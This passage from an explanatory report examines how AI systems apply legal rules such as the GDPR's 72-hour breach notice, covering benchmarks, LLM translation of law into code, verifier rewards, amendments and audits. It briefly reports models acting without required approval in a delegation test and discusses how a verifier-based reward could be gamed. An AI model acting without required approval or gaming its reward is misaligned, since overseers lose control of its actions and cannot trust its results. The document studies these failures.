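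A rule may also be strict on purpose. Everyone can calculate when a 72-hour notification deadline passes, and nobody has to assess the reasons for a delay to know whether a notification is late. If one extra minute didn't count, a clinic that was two minutes late would ask for the same treatment. The legislature has to draw the line somewhere, and a model that moves it when the public would sympathize makes the deadline less predictable for everyone.

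The most drastic way for courts to avoid results that nobody wanted is the absurdity doctrine, which lets them disregard the plain words of a statute when those words would produce an absurd outcome. *Absurdity and the Limits of Literalism* (Dougherty, 1994) describes a medieval English statute that made it a felony to break out of prison. Judges held that it did not cover a prisoner who escaped from a fire, since he should not hang "because he would not stay to be burnt". An English decision of 1836, quoted in *Statutory Interpretation, the “Nietzsche Rule”, and Stevens and Scalia in Zuni* (Chopra, 2012), allows courts to depart from the ordinary meaning only as far as needed to avoid the absurdity.

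John Manning objects in *The Absurdity Doctrine* that odd wording may reflect a compromise between legislators, which a court undoes when it departs from the text. Defenders answer that a situation nobody foresaw was not part of any compromise. Whoever is right, the doctrine is for extreme cases, and calling a notification late because it missed the limit by a minute is at worst harsh, not absurd.

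Discretion is a better fit for the clinic's late notification. A regulator can decide that a violation is too small to pursue, or issue a reprimand instead of a fine, which Recital 148 of the GDPR mentions for minor infringements. The notification is still late, but the consequences are minor. Agencies sometimes also have discretion over what a statute means. Sunstein (2002) argued in *Avoiding Absurdity?* that American courts let agencies depart further from literal wording than the courts themselves may.

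A third way is waiver, in which the person a rule protects gives up that protection. The friend can waive the $10 limit with a text message, but neither the clinic nor its patients can waive the clinic's duty to notify.

GPT-4o learned about the flour from explanations, but published judgments are a less reliable source for teaching a model these practices, because judges do not always give their real reasons. Dove argues in *Absurdity in Disguise* that courts rarely invoke the absurdity doctrine openly. Judges who dislike a result often declare the text ambiguous instead, which lets them interpret it differently. In the *Judge AI* (2026) experiment, sympathy for the defendant seemed to influence judges' decisions, but they avoided mentioning it in their written reasons. A model trained on judgments like those Dove describes would learn to find ambiguity in clear text without learning why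 the judges looked for it.

### Why a program cannot supply the missing exception

A formal encoding contains only the exceptions that somebody has put into it. A programmer who thinks of the burning prison can add a written exception for it, but the next unforeseen case will still be missing. The program could not apply a general clause such as "unless the result is absurd" by itself. A person would have to decide each case and enter "yes" or "no", as with the minister's discretion in the British Nationality Act program.

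A program also cannot detect that its result is strange. Suppose the clinic's clerk rounds 72 hours and one minute down to 72. Neither program assesses whether the extra minute matters. The Catala-style program returns "0 hours left" and lets the minute pass only because it counts whole hours, while the deontic checker reports a broken duty.

A trained model may notice, but it has no more authority to waive the rule than the participants in the flour experiment had. Unlike them, it can ask someone who has that authority. In one part of *DelegationBench* (2026), models received a standing policy and a task, and could either act or ask for approval. When the policy required approval, they acted without it in 2 of 600 trials. Those policies made clear when to ask, whereas an agent facing an unwritten exception has to recognise for itself that something is wrong. Training targets could teach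 models to do this with cases where following the rule looks pointless or harmful and the right answer is to contact whoever can waive it.

The driver at the red light has no time to ask. The clinic's agent doesn't need to ask, because it can send the notification at once, explain the extra minute, and let the regulator decide whether to overlook it.

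## Language models that translate law into code

Writing a formal encoding of a law takes skilled people a long time, and a trained model contains no explicit rules that people can read. Several research groups therefore combine the two approaches. A language model translates the legal text and the facts of a case into a program. A solver, software that works out the consequences of formal rules, then runs the program, so the language model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. Trainers can also reward the model when running its program gives the right answer.

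### A tax test that programs could pass

In 2020 Nils Holzenberger and two co-authors released SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment. It covers nine sections of the US federal tax code, which they edited to remove ambiguities, and contains 376 invented cases. In 276 of them the task is to decide whether a claim about the law is right, and in the other 100 it is to calculate someone's tax. The researchers also translated all the sections and cases into Prolog by hand. These programs solved every case, while the language models of the time struggled. The perfect score was partly guaranteed, because the same Prolog produced the tax amounts that count as correct, but it still showed that the hard part was translating English into Prolog.

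*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether newer models could do that part. Each model attempted the 100 tax calculations in three ways: answering directly, writing a Prolog program for both the statute and the facts, and translating only the facts while relying on the hand-written Prolog for the statute. In the last setup, the prompt also contained the five most similar cases with their translations. If a program crashed or ran for more than ten seconds, the case counted as unanswered.

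| Right / wrong / unanswered | Direct answer | Model writes rules and facts | Model writes facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

Of these four models, only o3 got more cases right by writing the whole program. But all four gave fewer wrong answers, because many of the bad programs crashed instead of returning a number. Using the hand-written rules instead of writing the whole program helped GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 a great deal but gave o3 and DeepSeek-R1 only a few more right answers. GPT-4.1 got 87 cases right with similar examples and 71 with random ones. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted an answer only if GPT-4.1 reached it both directly and with the hand-written rules, GPT-4.1 got 47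 cases right and none wrong, leaving 53 for a human.

They also estimated what the mistakes would cost a taxpayer. Overstating the tax costs the amount overpaid. Understating it costs a fifth of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and a tenth of the tax. An unanswered case costs $270, the average American's spending on filing. By this measure, o3's direct answers cost $6,432 per case on average, and its programs cost $47. GPT-5's programs were also cheaper than its direct answers, at $123 against $299, although fewer of the programs were right. However, the margin of error on the $299 is $288, because a few huge mistakes dominate the average. The measure also favors programs that understate the tax, since a taxpayer who underpays by $4,900 incurs no cost.

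### Cases the models may have seen before

SARA has been public since 2020, so later models may have trained on it. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested for this with a multiple-choice quiz. Each question shows a SARA case, three reworded versions of it, and "none of the above", and the model has to pick the original. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so the researchers put the original where the model seldom looks, and corrected for guessing with

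κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is how often the model picks the original, and p_e is how often it would pick that position anyway. A model that picks the original 82 percent of the time, in a position it would otherwise pick 10 percent of the time, scores 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 0.9, GPT-5.2 about 0.7, and the older GPT-4o between 0.25 and 0.29.

These scores probably overstate how much the models memorised, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reworded versions, and a strong model may be able to tell a person's wording from another model's without having seen either. Kordjamshidi and colleagues got better evidence by changing the numbers in the statutes and cases and recalculating the answers. On claims that involve an amount, GPT-5's direct answers fell from 98 to 73 percent correct. When it translated the facts into code and Prolog worked out the answers,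 it scored 95 percent before and after the change. GPT-4o, which showed the least sign of having seen SARA, scored 80 percent both times when answering directly.

The researchers' conclusion that the combined method is more robust is mostly fair, but it doesn't hold for every model. On tax calculations, o4-mini fell from 85 to 70 percent with Prolog and from 59 to 43 without it, which is nearly the same drop. Prolog also made every model 6 to 16 points worse on claims that involve no amounts. The researchers changed the hand-written Prolog statutes themselves, so the solver always had a correct version of the new rules. The experiment therefore shows that models can translate facts for an encoding that people maintain, but not that they can write the encoding.

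### Harder rules and generated programs

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*, removed the hand-written statutes. Their benchmark has 6,232 tasks: the 376 from SARA, 300 on airline baggage fees, 242 on American immigration appeals, and 5,314 on state housing law. For each task the model gets the legal text and the facts, and either answers directly or writes a complete Prolog program. The researchers report scores on a small "hard set" from each domain. These are the best results of the eleven models they tested without extra training:

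| Domain (tasks in hard set) | Best direct answers | Best generated Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts (35) | 41.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.8, GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Baggage fees (80) | 47.0, GPT-5.2-Codex | 95.5, GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Claims about tax (30) | 70.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.7, Kimi K2 |
| Immigration appeals (28) | 71.5, GPT-5.1 | 65.9, GPT-5.1 |
| Housing law (78) | 32.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.8, GPT-5.1 |

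The figures for tax amounts and baggage fees are percentages of correct answers. The others are macro-F1 scores, an average that gives both possible answers equal weight and comes to about 50 for random guessing. Most of the hard sets are small enough that the margins of error are 15 points or more, so the difference on tax amounts means little.

Prolog's one large success is on baggage fees, and it depended on solved examples in the prompt. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 95.5 with the examples and 25.6 without them. Every baggage case uses the same airline policy, so an example program probably already encodes much of that policy. The model then mainly has to replace the passenger's details, which is close to being given hand-written rules.

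The way the hard sets were selected may partly explain the cases where direct answers did better. Dou and colleagues had three models generate Prolog for every task and considered a task hard if at least one of the programs failed. After human review, some of these tasks became the hard set. A task that was easy to program but hard to answer directly was therefore unlikely to be included.

They also sorted the failures of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3, using tasks that the models failed in every attempt. With solved examples in the prompt, the failures were as follows:

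| Share of failures (%) | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Wrong arithmetic | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 31 | 42 | 22 | 6 |
| Claims about tax | 55 | 45 | – | – |
| Baggage fees | – | – | 100 | – |
| Immigration appeals | 42.6 | 11.5 | – | 42.3 |
| Housing law | 96.8 | – | – | 3.2 |

"Wrong arithmetic" includes wrong thresholds and miscounted bags. The solver rarely adds up wrongly, but it will faithfully carry out a badly written sum.

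The housing figure is consistent with 30 failures out of 31, and it suggests that models write programs that run but implement the wrong law. But the best direct score on housing was 32.1, far worse than guessing, and GPT-5.2 scored 17.4. When models score this far below chance on yes-or-no questions, they are agreeing with one another and disagreeing with the answer key. They may sometimes all make the same mistake. But the legal text in the hard housing tasks is also short, averaging 588 tokens against 2,219 for housing as a whole, so some excerpts may lack the provision that decides the case.

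### Right answers from wrong programs

OpenAI's o3 wrote a reference program for every task in DeonticBench, and the researchers used these programs to classify the errors. They accepted a program if it ran without errors and its answer matched the answer key. If it failed, o3 got one more attempt, and the researchers dropped the task if that failed too. People checked the encoded rules only in a sample.

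A matching answer is good evidence that a program is correct when the answer is a tax bill of $14,362, because a wrong program would hardly ever produce that number by luck. It is weak evidence when the answer is yes or no, and about 94 percent of the tasks have only two possible answers. If a program with the wrong rule is right half the time, the chance that at least one of two such attempts passes is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Some of the failures counted as "wrong rule" may therefore reflect a mistake in the reference.

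Article 33(1) of the GDPR shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a model produces three programs for the clinic with the stolen laptop. Program A is a reasonable translation, program B counts the 72 hours from the theft, and program C omits the exception for breaches that are unlikely to result in a risk.

| Facts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and discovery on Monday at 09:00, no encryption | Thursday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 |
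| Theft on Saturday at 09:00, discovery on Monday at 09:00, no encryption | Thursday 09:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 |
| Theft and discovery on Monday at 09:00, risk unlikely because of encryption | No notification | No notification | Thursday 09:00 |

If the task contains only the facts in the top row, all three programs pass and any of them could become the reference. A trainer who rewards matching answers would reward all three equally. The same problem arises when a model learns from labelled cases, but here a lawyer can read the programs and object to "hours since theft" in program B.

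### Training a model to write the program

Dou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, on these references. In supervised fine-tuning it learned to imitate them. In preference training, the reference was the preferred answer and the untrained model's own attempt was the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then used this reward:

| Result of the program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Runs and prints the right answer | 1 |
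| Fails to run | 0.2 × J |
| Runs and prints the wrong answer, or takes too long | 0 |

J is the number of predicate names that appear in both the program and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either. Predicates are the basic terms of a Prolog program, such as "spouse" or "income". A program that crashes but has a J of 0.5 earns 0.1, more than one that runs and gives a wrong answer. This ranking is sensible for legal work because a wrong tax bill can be harder to notice than a crash.

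Training helped most when the prompt also contained solved examples. After all three stages, the score rose from 15.9 to 60.4 percent on baggage fees and from 10.3 to 46.4 percent on immigration appeals. Without examples, the model still solved almost no baggage tasks. On claims about tax, its Prolog score rose from 29.1 to 54.0 percent, still below the 62.8 percent the untrained model scored by answering directly.

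Scores on tax amounts hardly improved, staying below 10 percent after every combination of training and prompt. Dou and colleagues conclude that current methods are not enough for exact calculation from rules. The set-up may partly explain the low scores. Because 35 of the 100 tax calculations were in the hard set, at most 65 remained for training, compared with more than 5,000 housing questions. During reinforcement learning the model could write no more than 1,024 tokens, while the reference programs for the hard tax calculations average 1,236. The two counts may use different tokenisers, but many correct programs would probably have been too long to finish. A fairer test would use a longer limit, more tax cases and a newer model.

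### Valid code and correct law

Other researchers have had models write in programming languages that people already use for law. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, used Catala, which lets a programmer write exceptions the way statutes do. They collected 591 French provisions, mostly on taxes and social benefits, with their published Catala code, and used 89 for testing. The model received each provision along with human-written declarations of the relevant terms.

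Models learned the grammar of Catala quickly. The share of GPT-4.1's programs with valid syntax rose from 2.2 percent with no examples in the prompt to 88.8 percent with 16. Two fine-tuned Qwen models, one with only 14 billion parameters, reached 93.3 percent. A program can follow Catala's grammar and still calculate every family's benefit incorrectly.

Lorenzo and colleagues had too few tests that run the code and check its results, so they judged its content by how closely it resembled the human version. Similarity is a poor substitute for such tests. One model lost points for writing "up to and including 30 April" where the human had written "before 1 May", although the two mean the same thing. In another sample, the model left out an exception that the French text introduces with "sauf" (except) and added a date condition that the text doesn't contain. A compiler would have rejected that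 program because its syntax was also invalid, but with the syntax repaired, nothing would have drawn attention to the missing exception.

Lorenzo and colleagues suggest that such drafts could help the lawyers and programmers who write Catala together, but say that nobody should use the code as it stands. That seems right, since the drafts save typing but people still have to work out what the law means.

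The evidence on whether translations preserve meaning is better for Defeasible Deontic Logic, which represents duties and permissions that other rules can override. Horner and colleagues had models translate 22 passages on complaint handling from Australia's telecoms code and compared the resulting rules with 52 written by experts. A rule matched fully if both its conditions and its conclusion had the same meaning as an expert's. OpenAI's o3 produced 57 rules, of which 44 had the right conclusion and 36 matched fully. A fine-tuned GPT-4o also produced 36 full matches, but with only 45 rules. In the final comparison, the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly, so most of the errors were in the conditions.

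These figures slightly understate the models' performance, because some of their extra rules covered parts of the text that the experts had left out. But rules that look right individually can fail when combined. One passage allows a company to close a complaint if it has complied with any of three later clauses. The models created a term for compliance with each clause but never used it when translating the clauses themselves, so the condition could never be true. They also used several names for the same fact, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", which a solver treats as unrelated.

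Even the examples in the prompt are debatable. The code forbids some companies from disclosing personal information about a complaint unless the consumer consents or disclosure is required to manage the complaint with the industry ombudsman. The sample translation requires them to disclose it whenever the ombudsman requests it, but it is at least doubtful that this exception to the prohibition creates a duty to disclose.

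The results for traffic law are similar. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, asked GPT-4.1 to translate 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions, into Prolog. Given 19 examples, it translated 12 correctly. It translated 15 correctly when the prompt told it to first identify who must do what, then describe the scene on the road, and then write the code. Where a rule required a safe distance, the model wrote a condition called "safe_distance" and didn't define it. That may be the most faithful translation of an open-textured word, but somebody still has to decide what distance is safe. Zin and colleagues also found that the programs often didn't specify which of two conflicting rules prevails.

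### A verifier as the source of the reward

Armin Heydari and Torben Leowald propose a more ambitious version in *Closing the Loop*. They borrow an approach from mathematics, where a language model suggests proof steps and a proof checker accepts or rejects them. In law, the language model would translate statutes and precedents into a version of Catala extended with duties, permissions and dates. A small, separate program, the verifier, would then check the result.

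The verifier first checks for category mistakes, such as adding a date to a sum of money, and for gaps and conflicts between rules. It then tests properties that must hold in every case. To prove that a tax bill is never negative, for example, it uses a solver to search for an input that produces a negative bill. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds. If one exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample.

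In the simplest form of the proposed reward, a program with category mistakes gets nothing. A program without them gets full marks if it passes a set of tests from legal commentaries and worked examples, and partial credit if it fails. Heydari and Leowald call this a perfect reward signal and argue that a model cannot game it, because a plausible answer can sway a human or another model but not the verifier. But a program that answers "no notification" to everything would still earn partial credit. Heydari and Leowald also describe a stricter version in which the verifier's verdict decides whether the reward is positive. They have not yet compared the system with others.

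For calculations, the guarantee is that the result follows from the encoded rules. One example is the German law on time limits. When an event starts a period, the day of the event does not count, so if a letter arriving on Tuesday 3 November 2026 starts a one-week period, the period ends on Tuesday 10 November. If the last day falls on a weekend or public holiday, the period runs to the next working day. The verifier would prove that the deadline never precedes the event and that the weekend rule never moves the deadline to an earlier day.

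Suppose the model's program wrongly counts the day of the event. The week then ends on Monday 9 November, a day early, and both properties still hold. A test might not catch the mistake either. If the letter arrives on Monday 2 November, the wrong program calculates Sunday 8 November, then moves the deadline to Monday 9 November because of the weekend, which is the right date. Heydari and Leowald's summary of the law, in which the period ends on the day corresponding to "the day preceding the trigger", could lead a model into this error.

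They promise less for open-textured argument. Their example is the power of the US Congress to regulate interstate commerce, where one test has five factors, including whether the regulated activity is economic. The program would have a field for each factor, and the model would have to enter "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" with a reason. The verifier can guarantee that the model has addressed all five factors in the right order, but not that any answer is sensible. For Article 33(1), the verifier could require an entry for each of the European Data Protection Board's risk factors. That would stop a model from overlooking that the patients are children, but the model could fill in every field and still conclude that publishing their records is unlikely to harm them. Using this check as a reward would mostly teach the model to be thorough.

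Somebody also has to decide what the right structure is. In the commerce example, one factor is whether the law ties the regulated conduct to movement between states. Heydari and Leowald would have the verifier flag any argument in which this factor "supports" the law, because the analysis should then have ended at an earlier stage. This means the factor could never count in favour of a law under the test it belongs to. That is a contestable reading of the precedents, and the verifier would enforce it on every argument.

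They acknowledge the general problem, which they call the specification gap. They write that the verifier checks the translation, but later concede that the program might encode the wrong rule and the verifier would then accept a wrong conclusion. They reply that the gap is strictly smaller than for ordinary language models, which can misread the law too and also miscalculate and invent things. This is convincing for tax bills and deadlines, but less so for questions with little to calculate, because translating into code adds a step at which the model can go wrong. On the SARA claims without amounts, every model that Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested did better without that step, even though people had already encoded the statutes.

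One way to narrow the gap is to translate the same text several times and compare the programs. *Closing the Loop* cites work by Samuel Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, who used a solver to check whether independent translations meant the same thing and reached 99 percent soundness on material outside law. A system can score well on soundness while rejecting a great deal, because soundness only concerns whether what it accepts is correct.

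The method would work well on the three programs for Article 33(1). A solver that searches for facts on which they differ would find the theft on Saturday, which exposes the error in program B, and the encrypted laptop, which exposes the error in program C. A person would then have to decide which answer is right, because two of three translations can share a mistake. If all three share one, the solver can't detect it. For example, all three programs omit the words "without undue delay", so they all give a clinic that could have notified on Monday afternoon until Thursday morning.

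## When the rule is amended

Even a correct program for Article 33(1) of the GDPR may soon be out of date. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data and privacy law that would rewrite the paragraph. Controllers would no longer have to notify the regulator of many breaches, and would have more time to report the rest.

### What would change

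The GDPR currently requires notification "unless the personal data breach is unlikely to result in a risk". The proposal would require it only for a breach "likely to result in a high risk" and would extend the time limit from 72 to 96 hours (LexBlog, 2025).

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can both change the proposal, and the Council has already changed its position on the number of hours. Its May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (Council of the EU, 2026), went back to 72 hours but kept the higher threshold. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, and *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it has 96 hours again. Anyone putting the number into code should check it against the agreed text, document 14756/26.

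| | Law in force | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | Unless a risk is unlikely | If a high risk is likely | If a high risk is likely | If a high risk is likely |
| Limit, where feasible | 72 hours | 96 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours |
| Where to notify | Competent authority | EU entry point | National entry point | National entry point |

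None of the proposed versions is law, and in December 2026 the limit is still 72 hours. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and can negotiate with the Council only after that. A model that searches the web for the deadline will find many pages that mention 96 hours, and it has to recognise that they describe a proposal.

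The new threshold would probably affect more breaches than the new deadline. Suppose the clinic sends a list of appointment times to the wrong patient, which creates some risk but not a high one. The clinic must notify under the current rule but would not have to under the proposal. If it can't tell how serious a breach is, the current rule normally requires it to notify, but the proposed wording makes that less clear.

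Under the May draft, the European Data Protection Board would publish lists of circumstances in which a high risk is likely or not likely, and review them at least every three years. What counts as a "high risk" in practice could therefore change again without any amendment to Article 33(1).

### Changing the code and the checker

Assume, for illustration, that the October version applies from Wednesday 1 March 2028. In OpenFisca, which stores numbers as dated parameters, the new limit takes one line. In simplified form:

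```
notification_limit_hours:
  2018-05-25: 72
  2028-03-01: 96
```

The threshold takes more work because an exception becomes a condition. In the new version of the Catala-style program, the drafter removes the exception for unlikely risks and adds "high risk likely" to the conditions of the general rule. The program then gives an empty answer for the misdirected list and stops with an error until the drafter adds a rule that no notification is necessary in such cases. Users also have to supply a new fact, because the old answer "risk unlikely: no" covers both the misdirected list and the stolen patient records, so it doesn't show which breaches are above the new threshold.

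In the deontic checker, one rule replaces the two old ones and the priority between them:

```
b1: breach, controller, high_risk_likely
      ⇒O  notice_within_96h ⊗ late_notice_with_reasons
```

The amendment reverses the effect of a missing risk assessment. Without one, the checker reported a duty to notify under the old rules because it could not establish the exception, but it reports no duty under the new rule because it cannot establish the condition. A clinic could therefore pass the check by never assessing its breaches, even if they were likely to cause serious harm. The encoder should make the checker require an assessment before it gives a verdict.

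### Why the old rule has to stay

A regulator who investigates a 2027 breach in 2029 will normally need the rule that applied in 2027. The system has to keep both the old and amended versions and select one by date, but it is not always obvious which date counts.

Suppose the clinic becomes aware of a breach on Monday 28 February 2028 at 09:00 and notifies on Thursday 2 March at 16:00, after 79 hours. If the version in force on Monday governs the breach, the notification is seven hours late. If the new limit also covers periods still running on 1 March, the clinic has until Friday at 09:00. The transitional paragraph that the May draft adds to Article 33 covers only where to send notifications, so it does not settle which limit applies. If the regulator wants to fine the clinic, the clinic's lawyer may also argue that a person facing punishment should benefit from a milder law adopted later.

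One effective date may not be enough either. The May draft allows 30 months for the national entry points to come into use, and controllers would keep notifying the authority directly until then. The threshold and the address for notifications could therefore change at different times, even though they are in the same sentence. A programmer can give each part its own date for a lawyer to check.

### Retraining a model

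To update a trained model, the trainer has to write new cases and train it again. The obvious cases don't help because their labels stay the same, so a model could learn from them without learning what changed. The pharmacy that waited two weeks to report 40,000 stolen prescriptions would still be breaking the law under the new rule, and the hotel chain that notified after 30 hours would still be complying.

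The useful cases are those where the verdict changes, such as a notification after 80 hours or a decision not to report the misdirected list. The trainer also has to find such cases in the old training set, because their labels would now train the model on the wrong rule for new breaches. A label such as "prohibited" doesn't record how serious the risk was, so somebody has to read the stories again. If both versions of the rule are formally encoded, a program could run them on every case once people have extracted the facts, and list the cases where the verdicts differ.

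New training also does not delete what the model learned before. Its pre-training text will contain many years of writing about the 72-hour limit and far less about its replacement. A model may learn to answer "96 hours" when asked about the deadline but still require reasons for any notification after 72 hours, because the second sentence of the article also contains that number. The model needs the old limit for older breaches, so the training data should keep it and include dates in the cases, with pairs that have the same facts but fall under different versions of the rule.

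GPT-5 became less accurate when Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in the tax rules. Memory of the original figures is a likely cause. An amendment could lead to similar errors, although the experiment did not test a real one.

Liu and colleagues tested changes to a policy more directly with CC-Gen, their generator of artificial company policies. After training Qwen3-32B on a policy, they gave it tasks in which new rules overrode part of that policy, and others in which a new policy replaced it. These are the success rates for the most deeply nested policies, after continued pretraining and then fine-tuning on different numbers of worked solutions:

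| Tasks completed (%) | 1,000 solutions | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 16 | 27 | 39 | 41 | 47 |
| Part of the policy overridden | 9 | 12 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| Whole policy replaced | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Without the continued pretraining, the model completed none of the override tasks and at most 2 percent of the replacement tasks. Liu and colleagues give the same 53 percent success rate for prompting an untrained model in all three situations, which suggests that they measured it once, on the original policy. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain.

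More training on the old policy helped the model handle partial changes, probably because most of what it had learned still applied, but it didn't help with full replacements. Even after training on 30,000 solutions, a partial override cut the success rate almost in half. Developers who plan to correct a trained policy later with a note in the prompt should therefore test this first. These results come from a single run on one fairly small model, and a stronger model may handle such corrections much better.

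The policy identifiers that Liu and colleagues use could also distinguish versions of a rule. A separate system would use the date of a breach to put either "Article-33-2018" or "Article-33-2028" in the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that one model could learn several distinct policies without losing accuracy, but two versions that differ in a number and a few words may be easier to confuse.

### Reading the current rule instead

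The main alternative is run-time reading, in which the model receives the current text whenever it has to decide. An amendment then requires a new document but no retraining. The developer can also keep the old document and supply whichever version was in force on the date of the breach.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that judge content against a written policy the developer supplies. The models reason about the policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI designed them for content moderation, where a forum may change its rules every week, and not for statutes. It cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate, and that reasoning about every item takes more time and computing power.

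Putting the text in the prompt works well when somebody already knows which provisions matter. With a long statute, the model may have to find them itself. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, tested a method they call Deontic Agentic Reasoning. They left the statute out of the prompt and saved it as a file, which the model could search and read with ordinary computer commands. It could also run Python for calculations. They tested nine models on the hard cases from DeonticBench, and the table shows six of them, with the search software that worked best for the leading models:

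| Correct answers (%) | Tax, text in prompt | Tax, lookup | Baggage fees, text in prompt | Baggage fees, lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54.3 | 69.2 | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.3 | 60.0 | 2.5 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.8 | 77.1 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 8.4 | 22.9 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.0 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 1.3 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that lookup helps frontier models and harms weaker ones on numerical tasks. The baggage fee results fit this conclusion, since all six open models did worse with lookup. The tax results fit it less well, because although four open models got worse, Kimi K2 improved and Qwen3.5-397B beat every proprietary model. There were only 35 tax calculations, so one case changes a score by almost three points.

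Speed explains part of the decline. Attempts were limited to ten minutes, and with this software the open models ran out of time in 24.9 percent of them, compared with 1.7 percent for the proprietary models. The software also affected accuracy, as Qwen3.5-35B got 11.4 percent of the tax calculations right with it and 37.1 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

On yes-or-no questions, lookup did better than the paper's summary suggests. Five of the six open models improved on claims about tax and five on immigration appeals, but GPT-5.2 got slightly worse on both. A developer can't assume that a model that calculates well with lookup will also classify well with it, or vice versa.

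Lookup can also use many tokens, because each command's output is added to the input for the next step. With simpler search software, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 401,000 tokens per case, roughly four times as many as the frontier models. Dou and colleagues expect token use to rise for much longer laws, such as the whole US tax code, unless a separate system first narrows down the relevant sections. For Article 33(1), a developer can avoid nearly all of this token use by putting the paragraph and its related provisions in the prompt.

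These tests used unchanged rules, so they do not show how well a model follows a new text that contradicts its memory. A developer who switches to the 96-hour version should test the model on notifications sent after 80 hours, because a model that still applies the old rule will give the wrong verdict on them.

### When training the policy in is worth it

Internalisation, which removes the policy from the prompt, saves money when

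n × s × c > T.

Here n is the number of requests before the next amendment, s is the number of tokens saved per request, c is the price per token, and T is the cost of preparing the data, training the model and testing it. If tokens cost $1 per million, removing a 50,000-token company policy from the prompt saves about five cents per request, or $50,000 over a million requests. Removing the roughly 100 tokens of Article 33(1) saves about $100 over the same million. Many providers charge less for text repeated at the start of every prompt, which reduces both savings.

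An airline with millions of customers and a long, stable baggage policy might therefore benefit from training, if the trained model is accurate enough. If the airline changes its fees every month, it incurs T every month and would do better to keep at least the fees in the prompt. A clinic with one breach a year would gain almost nothing from training.

Training can still teach a model skills that stay useful after an amendment, such as establishing the date of a breach, finding the version of the rule in force, asking for missing facts, and distinguishing a proposal from enacted law. The clinic's agent would need these skills whether the limit was 72 or 96 hours.

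## What an auditor can verify

An auditor who reviews an old decision needs to know which version of Article 33(1) the software applied and how it reached its result. *Closing the Loop* calls a legal AI system auditable if a reviewer can inspect the rule, facts and result at each step and find the points where the system exercised judgement. The auditor should also check whether the same facts would give the same result again, because if they would not, two clinics with identical breaches could receive different verdicts.

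### Replaying one late notification

In one version of the unencrypted laptop example, the clinic learned of the theft on Monday morning and notified the regulator, with reasons, on Friday, 98 hours later. In November 2026, its software classified the notification as late. An auditor examines that verdict in 2029, when the limit has risen to 96 hours, as in the earlier illustration. The notification is late under both the old and new limits, so the auditor can't tell from the verdict alone which one the software used.

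| Auditor's question | Program or deontic checker | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule? | The lines or rules that produced the result | The article named in the answer, if any |
| Which version? | The dated file | The model's version, whose training may mix old and new law |
| Which facts? | The recorded inputs | The prompt, but not which parts of it mattered |
| What discretion? | Inputs that a person had to judge, such as "risk unlikely: no" | Unmarked |
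| Same result again? | Yes, with the same file and inputs | Perhaps, with the same weights, prompt and settings |

With the Catala-style program, the auditor loads the 2026 file, enters the recorded inputs and gets minus 26 hours again. Catala keeps each piece of code under its legal text, so the auditor can also compare the two. Rerunning the deontic checker gives the same broken and fulfilled duties.

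A replay proves only that the verdict follows from the code and the inputs. If staff entered a false time of discovery because it suited them, or a language model mistranslated the article into code, the replay will reproduce the error.

An auditor of a trained model can examine its answer, any written reasoning, and the training set if the developer shares it. Reproducing the answer can be difficult when the developer hosts the model. In the test with the invented spacecraft statute, most of a model's errors disappeared within a month, although its name stayed the same. Even when the auditor can reproduce the answer, they only get the same text again. If the developer put the article of law in the prompt, the log at least records which version the model received, though the model may still have relied on an older version from its training.

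### Why a cited article proves little

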